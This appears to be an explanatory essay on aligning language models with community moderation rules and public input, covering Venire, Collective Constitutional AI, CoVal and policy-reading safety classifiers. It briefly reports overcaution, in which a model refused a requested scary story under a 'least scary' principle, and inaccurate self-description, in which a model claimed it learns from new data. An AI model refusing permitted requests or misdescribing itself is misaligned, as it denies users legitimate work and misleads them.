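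Language models generally scored lower on disputes between people than on undisputed human decisions. This is good evidence that the text of a comment often isn't enough to decide whether it breaks a rule, but that something outside the text might be. Over 84 per cent of the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey at least sometimes left the queue to find more context, such as the rest of the conversation, the author's history or earlier decisions. The language models had none of this context, and until somebody tests current models with it, it is too early to say that they can't handle these cases.

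Local practice also made a difference. On disputed cases, Llama 70B, the best of the six models, had about a 46 to 60 per cent chance of matching an individual moderator's action across typical subreddits. Moderators' experience mattered less. The model was only about three percentage points more likely to match a much more experienced moderator.

### Getting a second opinion

Having several moderators vote can make decisions more consistent. *Venire* began with interviews of eight moderators about whether they wanted this, and six valued consistency. The moderator from r/ChangeMyView said that people of every political persuasion need to feel they are "getting a fair shake or they don't participate." A moderation practitioner in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that people are more likely to break rules when they aren't sure what a community accepts.

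Others accepted some inconsistency. A moderator of a gaming subreddit thought it could be worth giving up some consistency to have diverse perspectives on the team. A moderator of a pregnancy support group didn't always agree with a colleague's decisions, but said "I agree enough, and that's enough for me." A fanfiction moderator thought whoever did most of the work should make the decisions. These are small volunteer teams, and half of the moderators interviewed mentioned workload or stress as a reason not to pursue consistency above all else.

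Venire therefore puts only selected cases to a vote. A machine-learning model uses the moderation log to predict how each moderator would decide, and it recommends a panel if it predicts disagreement. Any moderator can also send a case to a panel. A panel case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and moderators can't see how others voted until they have voted themselves.

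The researchers tested the idea in simulations with panels of up to three. On a large set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, sending just over 30 per cent of cases to panels achieved nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, where paid workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, about 60 per cent of cases had to go to panels for the same result, which would be a lot of extra work for volunteers. The second test had far less training data and, as in a real moderation log, only one decision for each training comment.

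In the simulations, panels also helped most when the first moderator's decision went against the predicted majority. On the toxicity ratings, sending panels the most controversial cases instead did little for consistency. This is because a majority vote corrects most occasional slips but doesn't help when the team is evenly split. If each moderator departs from the team's view with probability p, a majority of three does so with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.1, this is 2.8 per cent. If the team is evenly split, both probabilities are 0.5, and the decision depends on which three moderators are on the panel.

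Six moderators later tried Venire on old comments from r/ChangeMyView, pretending to be new to its team. They asked for a panel when they were unsure. One hesitated over a comment that called another user a Marxist, since some people would take that as an insult and others as a fair description. Most said the predictions affected whether they asked for a panel, and half said the predictions didn't change their own preference for removing or keeping a comment. The trial was too small and artificial to show how a team would use the tool over months.

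### Is disagreement noise or information?

Developers often treat conflicting labels as noise and keep only the majority label or the last one. This is sensible for much of the moderation record. For example, when a filter removes a comment about being "entrenched" and a person restores it, the filter's decision is no evidence of the community's values, and a developer should discard it.

The hesitation over "Marxist" is different, because thoughtful moderators can read the same rule and the same comment and still disagree. A single label hides that disagreement from the model. Some machine-learning researchers, who call their approach perspectivism, prefer to keep each person's judgement separate. They argue, among other things, that majority labels can reinforce the views of dominant groups. Disagreement can also show where a rule needs work. One moderator in the *Venire* interviews wanted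 to see where the team's decisions differed so they could discuss the rule and perhaps agree on a compromise.

I think the second view is right about disputes between people, but it is hard to act on because most cases have only one recorded decision. Suppose there are two teams of ten moderators. In one, all ten would approve a certain kind of joke, but each removes it by mistake 10 per cent of the time. In the other, nine always approve it and one always removes it. If the moderators share the work equally, both teams' records will show that about one in ten of these jokes were removed.

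Moderators' names would help to tell the two teams apart, since one person makes all the removals in the second. But names can also mislead, because moderators choose which cases to handle, and the one who removes the most might just be taking on the worst comments. The safest method is to ask several moderators about the same sample of cases, as Koshy and colleagues did. Venire's panels would produce such data as a by-product.

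Discarding every disputed case would remove many of the examples near the line between acceptable and unacceptable comments, which a model needs to learn where that line is. Samory compared comments that moderators had approved, removed or never reviewed in 49 subreddits. The approved comments resembled the removed ones more than the unreviewed ones, with similar levels of insults and toxicity. Automated tools trained only on removed and unreviewed comments would have removed over half of the comments that moderators approved.

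When moderators genuinely disagree about a case, how a developer should handle it depends on the model's job. A model that moderates can pass the case to a person, or to a panel if the team has time for one. A model that takes part in discussions can often avoid the problem, since it can argue well on r/ChangeMyView without calling anyone a Marxist. This caution would work badly on r/RoastMe, where the good jokes are often close to the ones moderators remove.

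## What happened when the public wrote a model's constitution?

A developer can also ask people directly which rules a model should follow, rather than borrow rules that moderators wrote for human members. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues, who ran it, believe it produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

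### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, though its tools couldn't balance the sample by race. The researchers invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter attracted spam. The participants were therefore Americans who took some interest in chatbots, at a time when about 58 per cent of the country had heard of ChatGPT.

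Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Everyone had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers wrote 21 starting statements because people in the pilots who saw no examples were often confused about what to propose. Some were bland, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The researchers expected others to be controversial, including one about putting the needs of marginalised communities first.

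Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which appears to be the number of votes per statement.) The researchers then cut the statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything too garbled to understand. They also dropped requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", since training a chatbot on a principle doesn't give it a way to contact the police. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it.

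Next they ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus. Polis places people on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that those who voted alike are close together, and then divides the map into clusters. It found two opinion groups. The score of a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with s. If there are more groups, the formula has one factor for each.

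Suppose one group has 70 people and the other has 30. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 75 per cent support overall, but its group-aware consensus score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If 72 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with another statement, it has about 71 per cent support and scores 0.50. Group-aware consensus therefore ranks the second statement higher, although a simple vote would favour the first.

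Neither would have made it into the constitution, because the lowest-ranked statement that the researchers kept scored 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85 per cent of each group agrees, or 95 per cent of one and 76 per cent of the other. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and worked down the public ranking until they had 95 there too. They wanted the documents to be similar in length because they thought this made their training method more likely to work.

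The ranking is less precise than its three decimal places suggest. If participants spread their votes evenly, each statement received about 139, of which roughly 50 came from the smaller group. For a statement near the cut-off, that gives a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. Half the statements scored above 0.70, so a fair number must have been close enough to the cut-off for chance to decide whether they were included. The group sizes are also uncertain, because the paper reports groups of 708 and 386, which add up to 92 more people than took part.

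*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is a little unfair, since either group can block a statement, but it does apply to minorities too small or too scattered to form a cluster. If 50 people in 1,000 reject a principle that everyone else accepts, and they are spread evenly across both groups, the principle scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily makes it into the constitution.

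The researchers then merged statements that expressed the same idea, so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Ten statements about bias and balance became four, for example. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, uses the word "harmless" six times. Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.

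### What people asked for

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in the developer's, which had 58 principles drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic (2023) published the public list with the overlapping principles in bold. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it had no close match for the developer's principles against giving medical advice or saying things unsuitable for children.

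Over half of the public principles encourage something, such as creativity or clear answers. This makes them better suited to preference tuning than the rules on Reddit, which are mostly prohibitions.

Voters showed little open disagreement. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed, so an even split scores 1. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement would score if 80 per cent agreed and 5 per cent disagreed. The researchers take this as a sign that public input could bridge partisan divides. It could equally reflect how general the statements were, since few people will vote against an AI being respectful. The researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and still disagree about how to apply it.

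The selection method also removed many of the statements that divided people. One statement asked the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another asked it to put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither got enough support from both groups, so the constitution has no position on the matter. This may be the right outcome for a chatbot that serves a whole country, but a developer looking for one group's values would want to know which statement that group chose.

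### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the developer's. Both had the same training data, prompts, settings and random seeds, so only the constitutions differed. The last two rows of the table show Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players, based on the choices of people who chatted with two models at once and chose between their answers. An older Anthropic model's score is fixed at zero.

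| Measure | Public constitution | Developer's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (the MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (the GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Rating labelled "harmfulness" | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last row is labelled inconsistently in the paper. In the table, the researchers label the scores "harmfulness", which would make the model with the developer's constitution more harmful. In the text, they call the same scores "harmlessness", which would make that model less harmful, and then conclude that people found it "slightly more helpful". "Harmlessness" is probably correct, because the section heading and the description of the method also use that word. In that case, the public's model did slightly worse. The difference is small either way, because a 22-point Elo lead means winning about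 53 per cent of comparisons.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers asked each model questions that didn't include enough information to answer them, and checked whether it fell back on a stereotype. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which may well be because one of the public principles mentions it. But with one model per constitution, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from involving the public and how much from the wording of a few lines that a developer could also have written.

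The public's model was also slightly worse at reflecting American political opinion. Its match with every group from "very conservative" to "very liberal" was two to three percentage points lower, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. The Americans who supplied its principles had asked for an impartial chatbot, not one that shared their politics. What people want from a model can differ from what they think themselves, and a developer who needs to know what they think would have to ask them a different question.

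### What the experiment left open

Huang and colleagues did not measure how well either model followed its constitution because they had no direct way to do so. They offered example conversations as preliminary evidence, and some are persuasive. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave the evidence that it was real, while the other model replied that it had no view on "controversial claims".

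Other examples are weaker than the researchers suggest. One public principle is to avoid giving information without high confidence that it is valid. When the researchers asked the model trained on the public's constitution whether it agreed, it replied that accuracy was important, but that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency. They counted this as agreement. Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked if it could learn new things, the same model replied "Absolutely!" and said it became smarter with more data. The model trained on the developer's constitution answered more accurately that its responses don't change with new experiences.

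The experiment also didn't settle what a model should do when principles conflict. The public constitution has one principle favoring the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter" and another favoring the least dangerous or hateful response. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model. They gave all the principles equal weight, so "Choose the response that is more convenient" counts as much as a principle against harming people.

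### Letting the public set aims and experts write rules

A vote on a rule reflects both what outcome people want and whether they think the rule will bring it about. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is judging a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. Alice wants the person to survive, but has no medical training and may pick a reply that makes things worse. Two people who want the same outcome can also vote differently because they disagree about what works.

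The researchers therefore asked the public only about aims and left the rules to experts. They worked on three kinds of mental health question: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans discussed what they wanted. The researchers scored each statement by its support in the demographic or political segment that liked it least, so the two statements in the earlier example would score 40 and 70 per cent. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the highest-scoring statements, seven mental health experts revised the draft, and roughly 300 more members of the public voted on it. The researchers kept the objectives that had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every segment.

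Support for the final sets of objectives ranged from 96 to 98 per cent, and was at least 92 per cent in every segment. A policy on mental health chats from an earlier project had only 76 per cent support. Konya and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to agree on objectives than on policies. This is plausible, but the objectives had already passed a vote, and it isn't surprising that nearly everyone supports good outcomes in a crisis.

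The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question. Several experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective. A rule's score for an objective was the share of experts who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, and its weight was the average of its scores over all the objectives. The average weight was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the experts often expected a rule to make no difference to an objective, or disagreed about its effect.

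A language model scores a chatbot's reply by rating how well the reply follows each applicable rule, from −1 to 1, and taking the weighted average. If a reply fully follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. On 65 replies, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with mental health experts' judgements of whether the replies served the objectives. A reply the experts approved of had about a 96 per cent chance of scoring higher than one they didn't.

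These are good results for a small test in a field with recognised experts, but Konya and colleagues did not train a model on the scores. They also looked for objectives that people shared, so the method does not yet help where the public wants opposite things.

### Asking about answers instead of rules

OpenAI already had a long document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) started from examples. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A third lived in the United States, and all had to read English.

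Participants never read the Model Spec, so researchers compared their views with it by having a language model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the document often allows more than one ranking. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's reading of the document, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

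The researchers turned these gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked those drafts against participants' written reasons. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the responses of a much larger group.

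OpenAI then decided which changes to adopt, without checking the final proposals with the participants. It had grounds for keeping control, because participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about mass political persuasion, or about children's safety when they rated erotica. Still, the process was closer to consultation than to authorship. In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, a statement with enough votes went into the constitution with little change.

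Another weakness of rankings is that they don't record why someone preferred a reply. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nonsense prompt, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", for which an annotator preferred the longer of two polite replies. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail, but the annotator's stated reason was that the shorter reply seemed a little snarky and dismissive. Most of the moderation record has the same problem because it consists of removals without a stated reason.

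Bell and colleagues used a machine to build a constitution from the reasons people gave for preferring an answer and from general statements about how AI should behave. The reasons were mostly about direct and correct answers, while fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. People have few occasions to complain about safety when a model already behaves safely. In a survey, people preferred this constitution to one inferred from choices alone, though models trained on the two performed about equally on standard tests.

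In the same study, OpenAI collected reasons in a more structured form. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts, and many contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted relevant Islamic context. The researchers published the full set and a shorter one with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter set often reflects the dominant views among participants.

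Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 raters. When two answers had different scores, an individual rater preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. The criteria evidently predict a group's average view better than any one member's. They invite others to use the method with populations that matter to them, and a subreddit would be an obvious candidate.

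### National constitutions

Some developers have begun to write principles for a single country. For the Swiss language model *Apertus*, developers drew up a Swiss AI Charter from Swiss and global constitutional norms. According to *Apertus* (2025), they then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who largely agreed with every principle, and had a language model use the charter to judge answers during training. This is the closest of these projects to using a community rulebook, because the developers borrowed existing norms and asked people about them afterwards. The high agreement shows that the charter is acceptable to Swiss residents, but not that they would have chosen the same principles or that the principles are distinctively Swiss.

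*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep disagreement in the text, using Denmark as an example. Citizens would suggest provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would mark each one as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the main one. A disagreement would qualify only if it persists after informed discussion, is held by an identifiable section of the public, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The two rejected statements about liberty and the common good might have been kept in this form.

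So far, Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a simulation, with 1,000 imaginary citizens and a committee of 50. The constitution stayed almost free of harmful provisions until more than 55 per cent of the citizens were trying to insert them. Much of this result follows from the assumptions that developers hold half the committee seats and are always honest, and that honest members recognise a harmful proposal 85 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of citizens are malicious, a harmful proposal would get on average about 14 votes from the 15 malicious members and five mistaken votes from the 35 honest ones, well short of the 25 it needs. When developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, nearly everything the committee passed was harmful.

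Even when everyone was honest, the committee built up a backlog, a problem volunteer moderators would recognise. It could handle 20 items a round, and after 100 rounds an average of 465 were still waiting.

### Rules made for a model and rules made for people

When people write rules for a model, they can cover behavior that community rules leave out. Under the public constitution, the model should ask for clarification, identify itself as an AI and resist users who pretend that its rules don't count. A subreddit has no reason to set such rules for its human members, so a developer who relied only on community rules would need to find these principles elsewhere.

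A rulebook has the advantage that moderators have already applied it to real cases. The Americans on Polis voted on principles without seeing how a model would apply them, and Huang and colleagues wish they had shown voters examples of a model's behavior. One of the principles that passed was "Choose the response that is least scary." When a user asked the resulting model for a very scary story about death, it refused. Moderators of a horror fiction forum would soon have noticed the problem with that rule and rewritten it or added an exception. Moderators on r/ChangeMyView have already tested their rule against rudeness through this kind of use.

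Exercises with a national sample are also poor at finding the values that set one group apart. A model trained to be "most friendly" and "least intended to bully anyone" would be useless on r/RoastMe, no matter how many Americans endorsed those principles. Voting within a single community would avoid this problem, but a method that requires agreement from every opinion group could still leave out differences among the community's members.

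The two approaches would work well together. A developer could use a subreddit's rules as the opening statements in a vote among its members, then ask them to rank possible replies to real posts. Moderators could turn the members' aims into rules they know how to apply, as mental health experts did in *Chain of Alignment*. A short list of statements would keep the voting manageable. If 100 volunteers cast 38 votes each on a list of 275 statements, each statement would get about 14 votes, far too few to compare opinion groups. But the median subreddit rulebook has seven rules, so every volunteer could vote on all of them and still have time to suggest missing ones. The volunteers may not be typical members, though, and people the rules have already driven away won't vote.

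## How can a rule written for people be turned into guidance for a model?

Moderators write rules for the members of a site, so a developer often has to rewrite them before they make sense for a chatbot. A model that judges members' posts can use many of the rules without changes, but one that writes its own answers needs a principle for comparing drafts, like the "Choose the response that..." sentences in the public constitution.

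### Where rules don't fit a chatbot

Some rules make sense only for a community's members. Rule B of r/ChangeMyView requires people to hold the view they post and to be open to changing it. A chatbot trained to follow this rule literally might invent convictions. A developer could keep just the openness to argument and write it as "Choose the response that is more willing to change position when the user gives a good reason."

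Other rules exist because members share a space. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss imaginary teams made up of real players: "No individual threads of any kind specific to your team or league." If everyone started a thread about their own team, other discussions would be buried. That problem doesn't arise in a private chat, where most users would probably want advice about their own team. A developer who applied this rule to a model's answers would prevent it from giving that advice.

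A ban also leaves open what to do instead. A member who obeys the Santa Monica subreddit's rule about paid shills could argue, ask for evidence or say nothing. To get a usable preference from the rule, the developer could add "Choose the response that deals with the other person's argument", though this is only a reasonable guess at what the moderators want.

Rules can also be vague. "Be civil" is a typical subreddit rule, and people disagree about what it covers. Konya and colleagues make a similar complaint about constitutions. Deciding which answer has "the most good qualities" is itself a value judgement, so a principle worded like that leaves the judgement to the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, built a system that expands a short description into a full moderation policy by searching the web. Models given these policies did better than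 models given only a definition. But a web search for "civil" would mostly find general ideas of civility, which don't apply on r/RoastMe.

Finally, a chatbot can't use many of the site's features. Reddit members can vote on posts, collect "karma" from other people's votes, and label their posts with "flair". Rules such as "Use the correct tags" and "No downvoting" are common, but neither applies directly to a model that can't tag or vote. The developer can safely drop the rule about tags. The ban on downvoting is harder to handle. Moderators may have written it so that unpopular opinions get a fair hearing, which a model could also give them, or they may just have been tired of complaints about votes.

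### One rule from start to finish

Under Rule 1 of r/ChangeMyView, a direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question. A chat has no equivalent of a direct reply, so the developer needs another way to specify when the rule applies. One possible principle is "If the user has stated an opinion and invited disagreement, choose the response that challenges a specific part of it or asks a clarifying question."

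Suppose a user thinks cities should ban private cars from their centres, and asks the chatbot to change their mind. Answer A lists the benefits for air and noise and cites the many cities moving this way. Answer B raises the problem of how a plumber would deliver a boiler, and includes the objection that a ban with enough exemptions might leave much of the traffic in place. The feedback model takes the request, both answers and the principle as input, and might give B a probability of 0.9, which becomes the preference label. To reproduce that label, the preference model has to score B higher than A by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers like B.

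A moderator would probably have removed A as a direct reply, so the label matches how the community enforces its rule. Without the opening condition, though, the principle would favour an answer that argued with a user who said they felt too ill to go to work. The feedback model also needs an option to mark a principle as not applicable. Otherwise it returns two probabilities even when the principle is irrelevant, and the developer trains on them.

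A less obvious problem is that a rule sets a minimum, but training on preferences can keep rewarding answers for exceeding it. One good objection satisfies Rule 1, but if the principle favours whichever answer challenges the user *more*, training will reward six objections over one, and then seven over six. Similarly, "Choose the least rude response" would keep rewarding blander answers even after they were polite enough for any moderator. A developer could avoid this by having the feedback model judge each answer separately, and creating a label only when one answer follows the rule and the other breaks it. Many pairs would then produce no label, so the method would need more pairs.

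### Supplying the rules at run time

The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and put the rules in its input each time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models built for this. They take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict with their reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could write its own policy on posts about cheating. An ordinary moderation classifier is not given the policy, and learns it indirectly from thousands of labelled examples.

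The main advantage of having a model read the rules at run time is that, as with Rules Hub, a rule change takes effect at once. A classifier would need new labels and retraining. However, the model has to read and reason about the rules for every post, whereas the heavy computing for a classifier is done once, in training. Even though OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of all computing power in some of its launches. A single subreddit would need far less. The larger of OpenAI's two safeguard models, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, runs on one high-end chip, according to its model card.

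Reliability is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests models on several policies at once and counts a verdict as correct only if it is right under every policy. By this measure, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct 46 per cent of the time, and the general-purpose model it was built from 33 per cent. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on each of seven rules, with independent mistakes, would get all seven right only 48 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't report the number of policies, so we can't work out the accuracy on a single one.

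OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reasons from a written policy. Few communities have that many good labels, given how many of their recorded decisions come from keyword filters. The model's written reasoning can mislead moderators because it sometimes includes policy language that isn't in the policy.

OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), and other developers have built similar models. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one about a fortieth of the size of OpenAI's larger model. It treats a policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and compares the model's scores for the two possible answers:

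P(yes) = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The answer is yes if the model's score is at least 0.5. The training data often pair one text with two questions, so that a violent threat gets a yes for violence and a no for a neighbouring category. This pairing is meant to stop the model from simply detecting unpleasant content. The model scored 91 per cent on the developers' own test of unfamiliar policies.

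Shieldstral did much worse on real posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. They judged 2.7 per cent of a random sample unsafe under Bluesky's policy, but Shieldstral flagged 34 per cent of the same sample. A general-purpose model from the same family flagged 10 per cent. Another safety model, Llama Guard, was trained on a fixed list of harms. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 score on the sample only from 0.14 to 0.24, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. A community that wants a model to apply its own rules is probably better off starting with a general-purpose one.

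Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy the general-purpose models received. Giving detailed guidance on what counts as a violation, with exceptions, helped more than explaining the reasons behind the policy. Compared with short definitions alone, the detailed guidance roughly halved the share of posts flagged and improved F1 scores by up to 25 per cent. So a model given only a short rule such as "be civil" would probably remove too many posts.

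### Recovering criteria from decisions

When the rules lack this detail, past moderation decisions may supply it. Kim and colleagues looked for the words and phrases that lead to removal in different subreddits. They took the removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected in 2016 and 2017, added comments that had stayed up, and trained a separate model for each of 97 subreddits.

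An ordinary classifier reads a whole comment at once, which makes it hard to tell which words it reacted to. Kim and colleagues used a design called a Partial Attention Transformer, which has to judge a comment in two pieces. "You asked a stupid question" might become "a stupid" and "You asked ... question". The model scores each piece without seeing the other, and the prediction depends on the sum:

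P(removed) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s₁ + s₂)))

If "a stupid" scores 3 and the rest scores −1, the sum is 2 and the chance of removal is 88 per cent. Because the model has learned to score fragments, the researchers could then give it a phrase alone and get a probability, which for "a stupid" would be 95 per cent.

They did this for tens of thousands of phrases and put the results in a table with a row for each phrase and a column for each subreddit. "Russian", for instance, scored 0.56 on average but 0.96 in r/politics, because members there were accusing each other of being Russian spies.

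The model lost almost no accuracy by working in pieces. Its F1 score was 0.80, against 0.81 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same decisions. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when given the official rules. Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT can already detect the most common violations, such as abuse and spam, and that the written rules often leave out the more specific criteria. That may be right, but the two prompts also used different questions, and the rules were probably newer than the comments. In r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, though the classifier trained on past decisions scored 0.82. Phrases such as "should I use" strongly predicted removal there, which fits the rule against threads about your own team.

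The table also showed that subreddits enforce similar rules differently. Many ban off-topic posts, but r/Games seemed unusually strict, since even place names such as "Utah" scored high there. Direct insults to someone's intelligence scored 0.84 on average across subreddits, and unwanted personal advice scored 0.57. One subreddit tolerated such advice much more than its treatment of other personal attacks would suggest, perhaps because people go there for advice. A single definition of "be civil" would therefore be wrong for at least some of these communities.

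Developers should not copy some of the recovered criteria. Kim and colleagues generated 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator, and 16 of 60 subreddit models predicted that moderators would remove all 50. In 16 per cent of subreddits, moderators had removed over 90 per cent of the real comments containing the word. That high rate seems to come from a dataset in which half the comments had been removed, whereas moderators normally remove about 5 per cent. Correcting for the difference divides the odds of removal, 9 to 1, by 19, which gives a removal rate of about 32 per cent. That rate is still high, but it hardly suggests a ban on mentioning moderators.

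Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, recover whole sentences, which are closer to principles than a list of phrases is. Their method takes pairs of answers and people's choices between them, and searches for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

A language model takes one pair of answers at a time and generates principles that might explain why one was chosen over the other, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For every pair, the language model then labels each remaining principle as favouring the first answer, favouring the second or not relevant. The researchers score each principle by subtracting the number of wrong predictions from the number of right ones, and keep the principles with the highest scores.

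In the most useful test for unusual communities, Findeis and colleagues reversed 65 ordinary human choices, so that the rejected option became the preferred one, and extracted a constitution from the result. On 65 new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 66 per cent of the time with that constitution and 27 per cent without it. With 324 pairs in each set, the figures were 61 and 34 per cent. So a few dozen examples can move a model a long way from its usual preferences, as r/RoastMe would require, though GPT-4o still got more than a third of the choices wrong. An older model, GPT-3.5, did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

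A developer could apply this method to a moderation record by pairing removed comments with approved ones from the same discussion. By default, the method discards any principle relevant to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. This removes accidental patterns, but it would probably also remove a rule against publishing someone's address, which people rarely break but which matters a great deal when they do. The developer would have to lower the threshold or add such rules by hand.

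Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy", non-unique compression, because it leaves things out and a different list might explain the choices equally well. If the approved comments are both longer and more polite, we can't tell from the data which quality the moderators cared about. The recovered principles are most useful as questions for the community. Moderators can confirm that they remove personal advice, and they may not have realized how often they remove criticism of themselves.

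### Do principles need cases?

People can agree on a principle and still interpret it in different ways. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models Bluesky's full policy, one labelled an obscene remark about Christ as intolerance and the other as rudeness. When the models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and their agreement with each other was only 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

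*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares the problem to one judges face. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that general words have a core of clear meaning and an uncertain edge, and that nobody can settle every edge case in advance. Courts settle them one at a time, and each decision makes the rule a little more definite. A model trained only on principles has no such decisions to draw on, so it interprets "fair" or "civil" according to how people used those words in its training data. The results may be good, but they are hard to predict.

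The essay also draws on Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who points out that people can agree about a case while disagreeing about the reasons. One r/ChangeMyView moderator might remove "You're an idiot" to protect someone's feelings, and another might remove it to keep the debate productive. They can give a model this example without first settling which reason is better.

A team at the University of Washington has proposed building collections of such decisions, called case repositories. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the researchers began with real questions, some from the subreddit r/legaladvice, and wrote several possible AI responses to each, from a refusal to specific advice. Legal experts explained which response they preferred and what would change their minds. For example, their preference in a case about legal strategy for a mobile game company could depend on whether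 many players were children. A language model then wrote new versions of the case that varied the important facts, and members of the public judged the responses. The team planned to use the collection to guide a model, but had not yet trained one on it when the essay was written.

Some evidence suggests that cases help. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that training on varied examples made a model safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, and generalised better than training on a fixed list of rules. The benefit of putting examples in the prompt is less clear. In the Bluesky study, the best model did about as well with past decisions as with the written policy (0.59 against 0.60), but examples made an open model about six and a half times slower.

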